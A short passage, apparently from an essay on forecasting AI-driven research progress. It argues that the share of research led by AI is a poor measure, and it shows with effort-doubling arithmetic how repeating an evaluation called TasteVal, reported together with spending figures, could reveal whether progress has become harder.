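The share of research that AI leads would be a particularly misleading measure of how hard progress is getting. It could rise smoothly to 100 per cent while progress per unit of effort collapsed, or stay at 60 per cent because a company preferred human supervision.

Repeating TasteVal would show fairly quickly if progress had become much harder. Suppose each doubling of the multiplier has taken the same amount of effort, effort doubles every year, and the next doubling is due in three months. If that doubling suddenly took ten times the effort, it would arrive after about 18 months. Until then, we couldn't tell whether only that doubling was harder or all later ones would be too. The following doubling would take about a month in the first case and eight or nine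 months in the second. A six-month pause would already be a clear signal, but it could also mean that a company had run short of chips, so the results would need to come with spending figures.
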